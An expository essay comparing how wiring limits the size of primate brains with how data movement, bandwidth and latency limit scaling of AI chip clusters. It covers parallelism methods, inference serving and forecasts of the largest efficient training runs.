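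The extra white matter doesn't keep the regions of a larger brain as well connected as those of a smaller one. In *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021) compared brain scans from 14 primate species. They divided each hemisphere into 50 areas, traced the nerve fibres by measuring how water diffuses along them, and counted how many pairs of areas were connected. In the Senegal galago, a small nocturnal primate with a cerebrum of 2.6 cubic centimetres (cm³), 52% of the possible pairs were connected, compared with 31% to 37% in the great apes, including humans.

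Long connections in particular were rarer in larger brains. In the galago, 63% of connections were longer than a fifth of the brain's length, compared with 59% in chimpanzees and 40% in humans. The corpus callosum also grew proportionally less than the cortex. The galago has one square centimetre of callosal cross-section for every 90 square centimetres of cortical surface, while humans have one for every 211. Routes between areas involved more steps in larger brains, and the two hemispheres differed more in their wiring.

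Seven of the species were represented by a single animal each, and this kind of scan both misses real fibres and shows some that don't exist. But the measurements of the corpus callosum come from ordinary scans, and they support the same conclusion. Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues (2014), in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, found the same tendency in humans. Among 138 people, both men and women with larger brains had clearly more connections within each hemisphere but only slightly more between hemispheres.

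Hänggi and colleagues were testing an idea that James Ringo and others had put forward twenty years earlier. Ringo's group trained simulated brains of two sizes to tell patterns apart, then cut the links between their hemispheres. The smaller brain lost more of its performance, which suggested that the hemispheres of a large brain already work more independently. If that is right, adding neurons turns a brain into a looser group of specialised parts. This may be a good way to organise a brain, and some researchers link it to human language. But doubling the number of neurons would not give each part of the brain quick access to twice as many neurons. Engineers meet a similar trade-off when they spread one computation over many chips.

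### Modelled ceilings on brain size

Hofman argues that wiring limits how large a primate brain can usefully become. He gives three figures, with separate reasoning for each, and puts the human brain at about 1,400 cm³ for comparison.

The lowest figure is 2,800 cm³, from a model of folding by John Prothero and John Sundsten. As a brain grows, its cortex folds more, which packs a large sheet into a small space and keeps connections short. Every fibre that enters or leaves a fold must pass through the opening at its base. The folds get narrower as their number increases, and the combined area of their openings peaks at a brain volume of 2,800 cm³. Beyond that size, the brain would gain cortical surface but lose room for the fibres that connect it.

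Hofman's own figure of about 3,500 cm³ comes from extrapolating the proportions of monkeys, apes and humans. In these animals, grey matter grows almost in step with brain volume V, as V^0.985, but white matter grows as V^1.241. What remains for the other parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum and brain stem, is:

V − a × V^0.985 − b × V^1.241

The constants a and b are fitted to the data. In small brains the remainder grows with the brain. But white matter takes a rising share of each additional cubic centimetre, and the remainder peaks at 366 cm³ when brain volume reaches 3,575 cm³. Hofman takes this as the point of greatest processing power. Beyond it the remainder shrinks, and if the trend continued to about 8,750 cm³, the brain would consist entirely of cortex and its wiring. He treats this volume as an absolute limit that no primate would ever approach.

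He also cites a model by Peter Cochrane and colleagues, which balances connections against signal speed and gives a best size of about twice the brain's present volume. All three models give answers between two and two and a half times our brain size, which is some support for a limit in that region. They aren't independent tests, though, because each assumes that a larger brain would have much the same design as ours.

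The step from volume to processing power is the weakest part of Hofman's argument. The formula doesn't measure what a brain can do, and it isn't obvious that a brain gets worse as soon as its cerebellum and brain stem stop growing. The result is also very sensitive to how fast white matter grows. Hofman's two exponents imply that white matter grows as grey matter to the power of 1.26, while Ardesch and colleagues found 1.10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.21. Putting 1.10 into Hofman's formula, and starting from the human brain, moves the peak from about 3.6 litres to roughly 100 litres or more. The two studies used different species and methods, so this doesn't establish the higher figure, but it does show that the data can't fix the ceiling with any precision.

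The sperm whale is another reason for caution, because its brain, at about 7,000 cm³, is twice the size at which Hofman puts the greatest processing power. This doesn't contradict his formula, since whales aren't primates and their brains have different proportions, but it suggests that the limit depends on the brain's design. Hofman allows that new structures or more specialised regions might change the outcome. A primate brain could also give up more of its long connections, as larger brains already do, which would save white matter but make its parts more separate.

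Wiring still seems likely to limit a growing brain before heat or energy does. Hofman cites calculations that heat and metabolism alone would not limit the brain until it was at least ten times its present size. His figures are best read as estimates of where the present design becomes inefficient.

### The largest system with a 10-millisecond round trip

Bostrom's calculation about distance is much simpler and allows a much larger brain. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, he asks how big a system can be if a signal has to travel between any two of its elements and back in less than 10 ms. At 120 m/s, a signal covers 0.6 m in the 5 ms available each way, so the elements have to fit in a sphere 0.6 m across. That sphere has a volume of 113 litres, about 80 times that of a human brain.

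Bostrom gives a volume of 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres for an electronic system. A sphere of that volume is about 1,050 km across, so a signal that crosses it in 5 ms travels at 210,000,000 m/s. His text gives the speed as 300,000,000 m/s, which would make the sphere 1,500 km across and its volume 1.8 × 10^18 cubic metres. He explains in an endnote that he assumed 70% of light speed, which is close to the roughly 68% at which light travels in optical fibre. The slower speed is more realistic and hardly affects the comparison. The signals are about 1.75 million times as fast as in the fastest axons, and because volume grows with the cube of distance, the system can be about 5 × 10^18 times as large.

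The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation assumes that every connection in a brain can carry signals at 120 m/s. At 27 m/s, the fastest speed that Liewald and colleagues report for the cortex, the sphere shrinks to 13.5 cm across and 1.3 litres, about the size of a human brain. At the median speed of 3.4 m/s that Ruthig and colleagues estimated, it is 1.7 cm across, about as large as a galago's cerebrum.

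The calculation also ignores bandwidth, because it fixes how long one message takes but not the room needed to carry many at once. At 5 m/s per micrometre of diameter, an axon has to be 24 micrometres thick to reach 120 m/s. By Wen and Chklovskii's formula, a brain 0.6 m across would have room for only about 600 million such axons, even if they filled it completely. That is less than 1% of the number of neurons in a human brain. The 113-litre brain therefore couldn't combine that speed with many long connections.

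Bostrom also leaves out the time that elements take to pass on a signal. A chemical synapse adds about 1 ms, so a route with several synapses in each direction would use up much of the 10 ms. Switches likewise delay messages between computers.

Heat matters more for the giant electronic system. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, points out that a compact machine is easier to supply with energy but harder to cool, while spreading it out lengthens delays. If a sphere 1,050 km across gave off as much heat per litre as a human brain, each square metre of its surface would have to shed about 3 gigawatts, around 50 times what a square metre of the Sun's surface emits. The machine would therefore have to be mostly empty space or use far less energy per litre than a brain.

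It's also unclear why the limit should be 10 ms. The human brain works even though only its fastest fibres meet that limit over long distances. Hari and Parkkonen report that some movements need millisecond timing, but people perceive a sight and a sound as one event even when they are 100 to 250 ms apart. The brain seems to process consonants over 20 to 50 ms and syllables over 200 to 300 ms. A limit of 100 ms would be just as defensible for many tasks and would make each of Bostrom's volumes a thousand times larger.

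A 10 ms delay may be far too long for a computer. Sandberg notes that the faster a system's processors are, the longer its internal delays seem from the inside. A neuron at Bostrom's peak rate of 200 signals per second can fire twice in 10 ms, while a 2-gigahertz processor completes 20 million cycles. If a reply had to arrive within two cycles, the round trip could take at most a billionth of a second, and the machine could be only about 10 cm across. A system the size of a dwarf planet could exchange signals as promptly as a brain does, but its processors would have to do a great deal of work between messages to make use of their speed.

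## How separate chips are made to work as one computer

To keep processors from waiting for messages, engineers use the fastest connections over the shortest distances and divide each job so that the heaviest traffic travels over those connections. Adding chips is the easier part, because computer hardware is more modular than brain tissue.

### What makes hardware modular

A new server needs power, cooling and a cable to join existing machines, whereas new neurons have to grow their connections to old ones, and nobody can make them form useful circuits on demand. Server makers follow set rules for plugs, voltages and message formats, so a new server can exchange data with machines built years earlier by other companies. Some of these rules are proprietary, such as NVLink, Nvidia's standard for connecting GPUs. Several companies share a rival standard, UALink. Another standard, CXL, lets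 processors use pools of memory outside their own server.

Computer memory also has addresses, so a program can request the contents of any location, including one on another chip, and read them exactly. A brain stores much of what it has learned in the strengths of its synapses, and no one can read these out in the same way. Because programs can read memory exactly, they can also copy it exactly. An operator can load the same parameters onto a thousand chips, or regularly save the complete state of a training run. If a server fails, technicians can replace it and restart the run from the last saved state.

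Software can also divide the same work differently. For example, a model that ran on eight chips can run on 72 once a program has worked out which chip should hold which numbers.

Connecting extra chips doesn't guarantee that they will be much use. *Compute Can't Handle the Truth* (Jung, 2025) reports that communication between GPUs often takes up most of the running time of large AI jobs. Jung's company, Panmnesia, develops technology for connecting chips and memory, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap by researchers from many universities and companies, similarly states that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it.

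### From the chip to the building

An AI chip gets data mainly from memory on the chip, memory attached to it, other chips in the same rack, and chips elsewhere in the building. Each successive source holds more data but delivers it more slowly.

On-chip memory is fast because its wires are very short, but it takes up valuable space on the chip and usually holds a few hundred megabytes at most. Groq's LPU, which uses only this kind of memory, can move 150 terabytes (trillion bytes, TB) per second, according to *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*. Most AI chips keep the bulk of their data in stacks of memory beside the processor. AMD's MI355X reads from these stacks at 8 TB/s, as Srivastava, Modi and colleagues note, which is about a nineteenth of the Groq chip's speed.

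Nvidia's GB300 also has 288 gigabytes (GB) of attached memory, which runs at 8 TB/s. NVLink connects 72 of these chips in one rack, with a total bandwidth of 130 TB/s, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell Ultra Pushes Agentic AI Performance to New Heights*. That is 1.8 TB/s per chip, or 0.9 TB/s in each direction. Beyond the rack, each chip has a network connection of 800 gigabits per second, or 0.1 TB/s.

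| Level | What a GB300 can reach | Bandwidth per chip | Rough latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory | Data in use at that moment | Tens of TB/s or more | 10 to 200 nanoseconds |
| Attached memory | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | Half a microsecond or more |
| Links within the rack | 72 chips with about 21 TB of memory | 0.9 TB/s each way | 1 to 2 microseconds |
| Network within the building | Thousands of chips | 0.1 TB/s each way | Several microseconds |

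The latencies are order-of-magnitude figures because they vary with the chip, the software and the number of switches on the route. Distance accounts for little of the delay inside a building, since light takes about half a microsecond to travel through 100 metres of optical fibre.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, keeps the same four levels but doubles the bandwidth within the rack and more than doubles the bandwidth of the attached memory. By November 2026, Rubin racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

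Even a chip that works alone can spend much of its time waiting for data. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates the limit for the H100, an older Nvidia chip. With one-byte numbers, the chip can perform about 10^15 multiplications and additions per second, but its attached memory supplies only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, so it has to use each byte about 299 times to stay busy. Multiplying two n by n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications, and the chip reads two tables and writes one, moving 3n² bytes. This gives n/3 multiplications per byte, so the tables need to be about 900 numbers wide. Dividing the work among more chips gives each chip smaller tables, and below that width the arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

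### Dividing one multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a large language model is multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. The model represents text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token as a list of numbers. Every layer multiplies that list by a table of weights, which make up most of the model's parameters. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. For example, inputs 3 and 5 with weights 2 and 4 give 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26.

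Suppose a model has 80 layers and represents each token by 10,000 numbers. Each layer has two tables of 10,000 by 40,000 parameters, so the model has 64 billion parameters. During training, it processes a batch of 4 million tokens at a time. A forward pass through the layers produces predictions, and a backward pass calculates gradients, which show how to change each parameter to reduce the error. The parameters are then updated once, and the next batch begins.

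Erdil and Schneider-Joseph identify four basic ways to share this work among chips. Chips can split a single multiplication along the batch or along the dimensions of the weight table. The only other option is to give different multiplications to different chips, by layer or by expert.

### Data parallelism and the cost of a shared total

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips has a complete copy of the model and processes a share of the batch. The copies run independently for most of the work, but each calculates gradients only from its own tokens. Before the update, an operation called an all-reduce adds up these gradients and sends the total to every copy.

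Suppose N chips each hold one number and all of them need the sum. No chip can have it until the numbers from the other N − 1 chips have reached it, directly or through others, which takes at least N − 1 messages. At that point the other N − 1 chips still lack the sum, and each has to receive at least one more message. Together the chips therefore receive at least 2(N − 1) numbers, an average per chip of:

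2(N − 1)/N

Each chip's traffic is 1.5 numbers for every number in the sum when four chips take part, 1.75 with eight and 1.998 with a thousand. It stays below two however many chips are added.

Four chips can achieve this minimum for a long list of numbers by forming a ring and cutting the list into quarters. Each chip passes a different quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own figures and passes the result on. After three steps, every chip has the final total for one quarter. Passing the finished quarters around the ring takes three more steps. Over all six steps, each chip receives six quarters, or one and a half lists. Some network switches can do the adding, which roughly halves the traffic.

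In the example model, each copy receives up to 128 billion numbers per update. At two bytes per number, that is 256 GB, which takes 2.6 seconds over a connection of 0.1 TB/s. If a copy is spread over eight chips, each chip exchanges only an eighth of the gradients, and the time falls to about 0.3 seconds. The amount of data exchanged doesn't depend on the batch size, so with a larger batch the chips do more computation for the same traffic.

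Latency adds a second cost. Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, gives the time for an all-reduce as:

2(N − 1)/N × M/B + 2(N − 1) × α

M is the amount of data, B is the bandwidth of a link and α is the latency of one step. With 1,000 chips, links of 0.1 TB/s and a latency of 5 microseconds per step, sending 100 GB takes 2 seconds, plus 0.01 seconds of latency. Sending 1 MB takes 20 microseconds, but the latency is still 0.01 seconds, 500 times as long. Passing data up and down a tree instead of around a ring takes fewer steps, but short messages among many chips remain inefficient.

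### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits each weight table across chips. In the small example, one chip could calculate 2 × 3 = 6 and another 4 × 5 = 20. They would then have to exchange and add these partial sums to get the output, 26. This requires an all-reduce within every layer, in both the forward and the backward pass, and the next layer can't start without the result.

With eight chips, each receives 2.8 million numbers, or 5.6 megabytes, for every token in the example. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so if each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, the arithmetic takes 48 microseconds. Receiving the data takes another 6 microseconds over the links in the rack, but 56 microseconds over the building's network. The slower transfer would take longer than the arithmetic, so engineers try to keep tensor parallelism inside a rack.

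With only a few chips, total traffic grows in proportion to N − 1, where N is the number of chips. With many chips, it is better to cut the tables both lengthways and crossways, so that total traffic grows with the square root of N. Quadrupling the number of chips then doubles total traffic, so each chip handles half as much data as before. But each chip also does only a quarter of the arithmetic, so communication still takes up a growing share of its time.

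### Pipeline parallelism

In pipeline parallelism, the first chip holds the first few layers, the second chip holds the next few, and so on. For each token, a chip sends the next chip only the 10,000 numbers that represent the token, and a gradient of the same size comes back later. This is very little data, but the chips have to take turns.

If the whole batch moved through eight stages at once, only one stage would ever be working, and each chip would be idle seven eighths of the time. Engineers therefore split the batch into smaller pieces, so that the first stage can start on the second piece while the second stage works on the first. With P stages and m pieces, the last stage waits P − 1 steps for its first piece and then works for m steps. The backward pass has the same pattern in reverse, and every stage has the same amount of work. The idle fraction is therefore:

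(P − 1)/(P − 1 + m)

With eight stages, the chips are idle 47% of the time with 8 pieces, 18% with 32 and 10% with 64. But each stage must read its weights from memory again for every piece, and very small pieces make the tables too narrow to keep the chip busy.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe two ways to reduce this idle time. The first gives each chip several separate groups of layers, so that every piece passes through the pipeline more than once. With five groups per chip and 32 pieces, the idle fraction drops from 18% to 4%, but the number of transfers between stages rises from 7 to 39 in each direction. The second rearranges the backward pass. Earlier stages need only the gradients of the numbers they sent forward, so a chip can calculate these first and calculate the gradients of its own weights later, when it would otherwise be idle. In principle this removes the idle time, but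 it needs about twice as much memory and at least 2P − 1 pieces for P stages, or 15 for eight stages.

### Expert parallelism

Most leading language models now use a "mixture of experts", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs Supercharge MoE AI, Boosting Performance Up to 10X*. Each layer has many sets of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router selects one or a few for each token. Such a model can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. In expert parallelism, different chips hold different experts, and the numbers for each token go to the chips that hold its selected experts.

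The volume of data sent between chips grows with the number of tokens and layers, but hardly at all with the number of chips once there are many. If the router picks one of eight chips at random, a token has a 7 in 8 chance of having to move to another chip. With 64 chips, the chance is 63 in 64. Sending each token to several experts adds traffic, because the chips then have to combine the experts' outputs.

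Popular experts can also overload some chips while others do little work. Kimi K3, an openly available model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses a routing method designed to balance the load when the experts are spread over many chips, according to GMI Cloud's *Kimi K3*. Software can also hide some of the delay by sending one set of data while the chip calculates with another, which NVIDIA lists among the reasons for the GB300 rack's performance.

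### Using the four methods together

The table compares the four methods for the example model, with eight chips and a batch of 4 million tokens. The last row is for a version of the model in which each layer has eight experts of the original size and uses one per token.

| Method | What the chips send | When | Numbers sent per token, all chips together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients of the weights | Once per update | 224,000 |
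| Tensor | Partial sums | Several times per layer | 22.4 million |
| Pipeline | Outputs of one stage and their gradients | At each boundary between stages | 140,000 |
| Expert | Each token's numbers and their gradients | Between layers | 1.4 million |

Each method becomes inefficient if engineers push it too far, so large training runs combine them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that if the only goal were to minimize total network traffic, a large cluster with 16 times as many chips should have twice as many copies of the model, twice as many pipeline stages and four times as much tensor parallelism. Real designs also have to allow for latency, memory and slower communication between racks. A common arrangement keeps tensor and expert traffic within racks and uses the slower network between them for gradients and pipeline stages. This resembles the cortex, which also has dense local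 connections and sparse long ones.

These methods work across thousands of chips. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* describes a training benchmark in which Nvidia's largest entry used 10,240 GB300 chips in 160 racks, and Google's used 8,192 of its TPUs. Hardwareluxx also mentions SpaceX's Colossus 2, with 550,000 Nvidia chips, but that is the number installed, not the number that can work on a single job.

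### Serving many requests

Inference, unlike training, has no updates to synchronise, so copies of a model in different buildings can answer unrelated questions without exchanging data.

In Nvidia's own results, this kind of work scales almost in proportion to the number of chips. Its benchmark table, *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, lists 70,326 tokens per second for 8 B300 chips running the model DeepSeek R1, and 2,494,310 for 288 GB300 chips, which use the same silicon. That is 35.5 times the output from 36 times as many chips. The table gives total output but not how quickly each user gets an answer.

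A system's total output can be far higher than the speed each user gets. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites a test of a Rubin system that produced 48,929 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, but only 32 for each user. For one request in ten, the first token took more than nine seconds to appear. With five simultaneous requests, each user got 161 tokens per second, but total output fell to 804.

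Requests within one conversation are less independent, because the model reuses intermediate results from the earlier text. If the next request goes to a chip that can't access those results, the chip has to calculate them again. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour test by WEKA and Nebius in which adding a shared store for these results raised the output of the same eight chips 3.7-fold. Both companies sell such infrastructure, but the result fits the point that memory can matter as much as arithmetic.

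### Why one request may still need many chips

Large models often don't fit on one chip. Reddi's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, which needs 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, while an H100 has 80 GB. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 TB even in a compressed number format, so it would need at least six GB300s or twenty H100s, before counting memory for users' text. NVLink connects H100s only in groups of eight, so a system of twenty H100s would have to send some of its traffic over the slower network.

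More chips can also make each answer faster. To produce a token, the hardware has to read the weights it uses from memory, along with the stored results for the text so far. The weights in the 64-billion-parameter example take up 128 GB, so a chip that reads 8 TB/s needs 16 milliseconds to read them and can produce at most about 60 tokens per second for one user. Eight chips can each read an eighth of the weights in 2 milliseconds, although they then have to exchange partial sums in every layer. Chips normally read the weights once for many users, which raises total output but doesn't shorten the read.

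The research organisation Epoch AI has tried to measure these effects with its Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in a typical task for an AI agent, with about 262,000 tokens of stored text and 1,000 new ones.

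On this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 and 8 times that of an H200, although its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times that of either chip. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100 but more and faster memory, and its capacity on the index is about three times as high.

The links between chips matter too. Nexithon Technologies reports that, on the index, GB300s in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight. This is the most direct evidence that a larger group helps, because the silicon is the same. A larger group can hold one copy of a big model and spread its experts across the chips, which leaves more memory for users' text.

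Measurements so far show a smaller advantage. SemiAnalysis tested a model with 744 billion parameters at 148 tokens per second for each user, and the groups of 72 produced 1.6 times as many tokens per chip as the groups of eight. In SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*, which sets a slower pace of 50 tokens per second, the ratio was 1.3. The two tests used different models, and the second also used different software on each system, so they can't show how much of the difference between the ratios is due to the pace. The index also overestimates output in at least one case, as GB300s running Kimi K3 achieved only about half the throughput it predicted.

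## Where adding chips stops speeding up one training run

A single request may need dozens of chips, but a large training run has to keep tens of thousands synchronized for months. At that scale, even a tiny share of sequential work limits the speedup from adding chips, as Amdahl's law describes. Suppose a job would take one chip 100 million hours, including 200 hours of work that can't be split among chips. It would take 1,200 hours with 100,000 chips and 300 hours with a million, so ten times as many chips would make it only four times as fast.

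Gustafson replied that people give bigger machines bigger jobs. His argument works best if the sequential part of the job stays the same, but in AI training that part grows because larger models usually have more layers and need more updates.

### Why layers and updates have to come in order

Each layer of a model works on the output of the layer before it, so the layers must run in order. The backward pass also goes through them one at a time, in reverse. Updates must happen in sequence too, because the gradients for each batch depend on the parameters produced by the previous update.

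According to the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the best use of a given amount of computing is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore train on about 20 trillion tokens, which takes 5 million updates in batches of 4 million tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify each layer to two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. If the model has 120 layers, each update needs 480 multiplications in sequence, and the whole run needs 2.4 billion.

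The total arithmetic in the run is proportional to:

updates × layers × (height of weight table × width of weight table × batch size)

Chips can share the work inside the brackets, but the updates must run one after another, and so must the layers within each update. Pipelines let chips work on different layers at once, but only by giving them different pieces of the batch, which leaves less of the work inside the brackets to divide among other chips.

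To keep the training time the same, the number of chips has to grow as fast as the total arithmetic. The arithmetic in each step, meaning one layer during one update, grows more slowly. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline assumptions, a run with 100 times the arithmetic trains a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data. The model has about 1.9 times as many layers and goes through about 4.6 times as many updates, so each step has only about 12 times as much arithmetic. With 100 times as many chips, each chip has less than an eighth as much to do per step.

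### The critical batch size

A larger batch helps up to a point, because it gives the chips more work to share and reduces the number of updates. The gradient from a batch is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll, and more tokens make it more accurate. Once the estimate is good enough to show which way to change the parameters, further accuracy is of little use.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take a formula for this from a 2018 paper by McCandlish and colleagues. If b is the batch size, the progress from one update is roughly:

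maximum progress / (1 + b_noise/b)

Here b_noise measures how much the gradient varies between samples. When b is a hundredth of b_noise, quadrupling the batch gives 3.9 times as much progress per update, so almost no data is wasted. When b equals b_noise, each update makes half the maximum progress, and quadrupling the batch raises this only to 80%. The run then uses four times as much data per update for 1.6 times the progress. These diminishing returns set in around the critical batch size, which equals b_noise in this formula.

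The critical batch size should rise as a model improves. Early in training, the model makes large errors that a small sample reveals, but the errors that remain later are subtler and take more data to detect. The rate of this rise affects the size of the largest possible run more than almost any other factor.

### Three bottlenecks

As each chip's share of the work shrinks, it first has trouble with its own memory. Because an H100 has to use each byte about 299 times to stay busy, the tables it multiplies have to satisfy:

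1/M + 1/N + 1/K ≤ 1/299

M and K are the dimensions of the chip's piece of the weight table, and N is the number of tokens the chip processes at once. If N is 400, that piece has to be about 2,400 by 2,400 numbers. If N is below 299, no weight table is large enough.

Pipelines make this problem worse because they cut the batch into pieces. A pipeline of 100 stages needs about 200 pieces to avoid idle time, so a batch of 4 million tokens yields pieces of 20,000 tokens, each split among all the copies of the model. At 16-bit precision, a server with eight H100s needs about 590 tokens at a time to avoid being slowed by memory, so by this estimate only about 34 copies can share a piece. Very large clusters might avoid the limit by keeping all the weights in on-chip memory, which is much faster.

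The second bottleneck is the network between chips, because tensor parallelism reduces each chip's arithmetic faster than it reduces the chip's share of the traffic. The same server needs a piece of the weight table measuring about 26,400 by 26,400 numbers for its calculations to last as long as the exchange of partial sums.

More chips still speed up the run when bandwidth is the bottleneck. Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that does useful work, typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times as many chips then make the run about five times as fast, which is wasteful but may be worth the money when the run is urgent.

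Latency is different because it eventually stops any further gain. Sending even a tiny message over InfiniBand, a common network for AI clusters, takes about a microsecond. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that an A100, the chip before the H100, needs at least 4.5 microseconds to perform a matrix multiplication with Nvidia's standard software, however small the matrices are. They allow 9 microseconds in total for each step. In the run that trained Falcon-180B, a large language model from 2023, one multiplication took about a thousand microseconds, so the delay hardly mattered.

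Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the same research, turns this delay into a maximum model size:

parameters ≤ (training time × batch size) / (80 × layers × latency)

The 80 comes from 20 tokens per parameter and four multiplications per layer. The trillion-parameter model's 2.4 billion steps take at least 6 hours at 9 microseconds each, which is a small part of a three-month run. With 400 trillion parameters and the same batch size and number of layers, the steps take about 100 days, so latency alone uses up the three months and adding chips doesn't help.

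### How large a run the model allows

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs and searched for the best way to divide each one among the chips. They counted scaling as efficient until utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For a dense model (one without mixture-of-experts layers) trained on H100s, efficient scaling ended at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of that size would need about 2.5 million H100s even if every chip worked at full speed. The latency barrier was about a thousand times higher, at 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

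The H100's efficient limit was slightly lower than the A100's, at 3 × 10^28, even though the H100 is a much faster chip. Nvidia had improved the chip's arithmetic speed more than its bandwidth, so the H100 spends more time waiting for data. Mixture-of-experts models had a somewhat higher limit on H100s than ordinary models, at 7 × 10^28.

All these figures are rough. In the simplified version of the calculation, the limit rises with the square of the batch size and of the training time, and falls with the square of the number of layers. A batch three times as large therefore allows a run nine times as large. The table shows how much the limit for ordinary models changes under different assumptions.

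| Assumption | Largest efficient three-month run |
|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight, baseline batch sizes | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| All latencies ten times lower | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| NVLink speeds between all chips | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Both hardware improvements | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Batch sizes from Zhang and colleagues (2024) | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Batch sizes from DeepSeek (2024) | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

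Better hardware helps most when bandwidth and latency improve together. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut in latency may be the most that is possible with technology like today's, because a message between chips would then take only a few times as long as a read from a chip's own memory. According to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware.

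Larger batches raise the limit much further. The DeepSeek figure is above the original latency barrier because larger batches require fewer updates, which raises that barrier too. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this figure rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models trained on more data than the Chinchilla law recommends.

Wider and shallower models would also help, since each layer has more work to divide among chips and there are fewer layers to run in sequence. Researchers know little about how much this would reduce performance. The baseline assumption, that the number of layers grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.27, describes the models in the Chinchilla study, which didn't test whether those shapes were the best.

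Another option is to train on fewer tokens, which cuts the number of updates but uses computing less efficiently. Many developers do the opposite and train smaller models on more data, partly because small models are cheaper to run. With the same amount of arithmetic, a model with a quarter of the parameters can train on four times as many tokens. At the same batch size, it needs four times as many updates and has smaller tables to divide among chips, so it reaches the limits sooner.

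At the upper end of the table, money may matter more than data movement. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

### Later evidence on batch size

The baseline forecast assumes that the critical batch size grows as training compute to the power of 1/6. Zhang and colleagues found that it depends mainly on the number of training tokens, D, and grows as D^0.47. Under the Chinchilla law, tokens grow with the square root of compute, so the critical batch size would grow as compute to the power of about 0.24, which is faster than the baseline but slower than DeepSeek's 0.33.

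Later papers support the dependence on data. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fitted a formula in which the number of updates needed at each batch size changes with the amount of data but hardly at all with the size of the model. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size rises during a single run, as the theory predicts. A fixed batch size is therefore larger than necessary at the start and smaller than it could be at the end, so developers can gain some speed by increasing it during the run.

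The size of the effect is less certain. Epoch AI gives Zhang's law as 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens, while *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives it as 22.91 × D^0.47. For a training run of 20 trillion tokens, the formulas allow batches of about 32 million and 41 million tokens, eight to ten times the usual assumption of 4 million. But this is a long extrapolation, since the 2025 paper applied the law only to runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens.

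One experiment suggests that Zhang's law may underestimate the critical batch size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained models on 10.4 billion tokens with four batch sizes. For that much data, the law predicts a critical batch size of around 1 million tokens. The best achievable loss, a measure of prediction error, differed by at most 0.001 across batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, and by at most 0.004 when the 2-million-token batch was included. The authors concluded that all four sizes were below the critical one. Their different method of updating the parameters may explain some of the discrepancy with Zhang's law, and the critical size also depends on how much extra error counts as significant.

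Developers may not want to use a batch as large as the critical size. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical size from the optimal batch size, which gives the best final model. A company with plenty of time would choose the optimal size, but one that wants to use more chips may accept a slightly worse result from each token.

These results make the estimate of 3 × 10^30 FLOP more plausible than it was in 2024, and the baseline of 2 × 10^28 looks pessimistic. But the number of updates still grows with the amount of data, D. If batch size grows as D^0.47, ten times as much data requires about 3.4 times as many updates.

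### Is trouble arriving on schedule?

In late 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected utilisation to start falling in about three years. They assumed that the largest runs would grow 4.2-fold a year and could grow about a hundredfold before reaching that point. Epoch AI's summary also gives three years, but its figures imply about four, because it puts the largest known run at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 1/400 of the limit, and assumes four- to fivefold growth a year. These estimates put the start of the decline between roughly late 2027 and late 2028.

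According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run by late 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is one-fortieth of the 2 × 10^28 FLOP limit. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest runs would reach the limit in 2.3 years, in early 2029.

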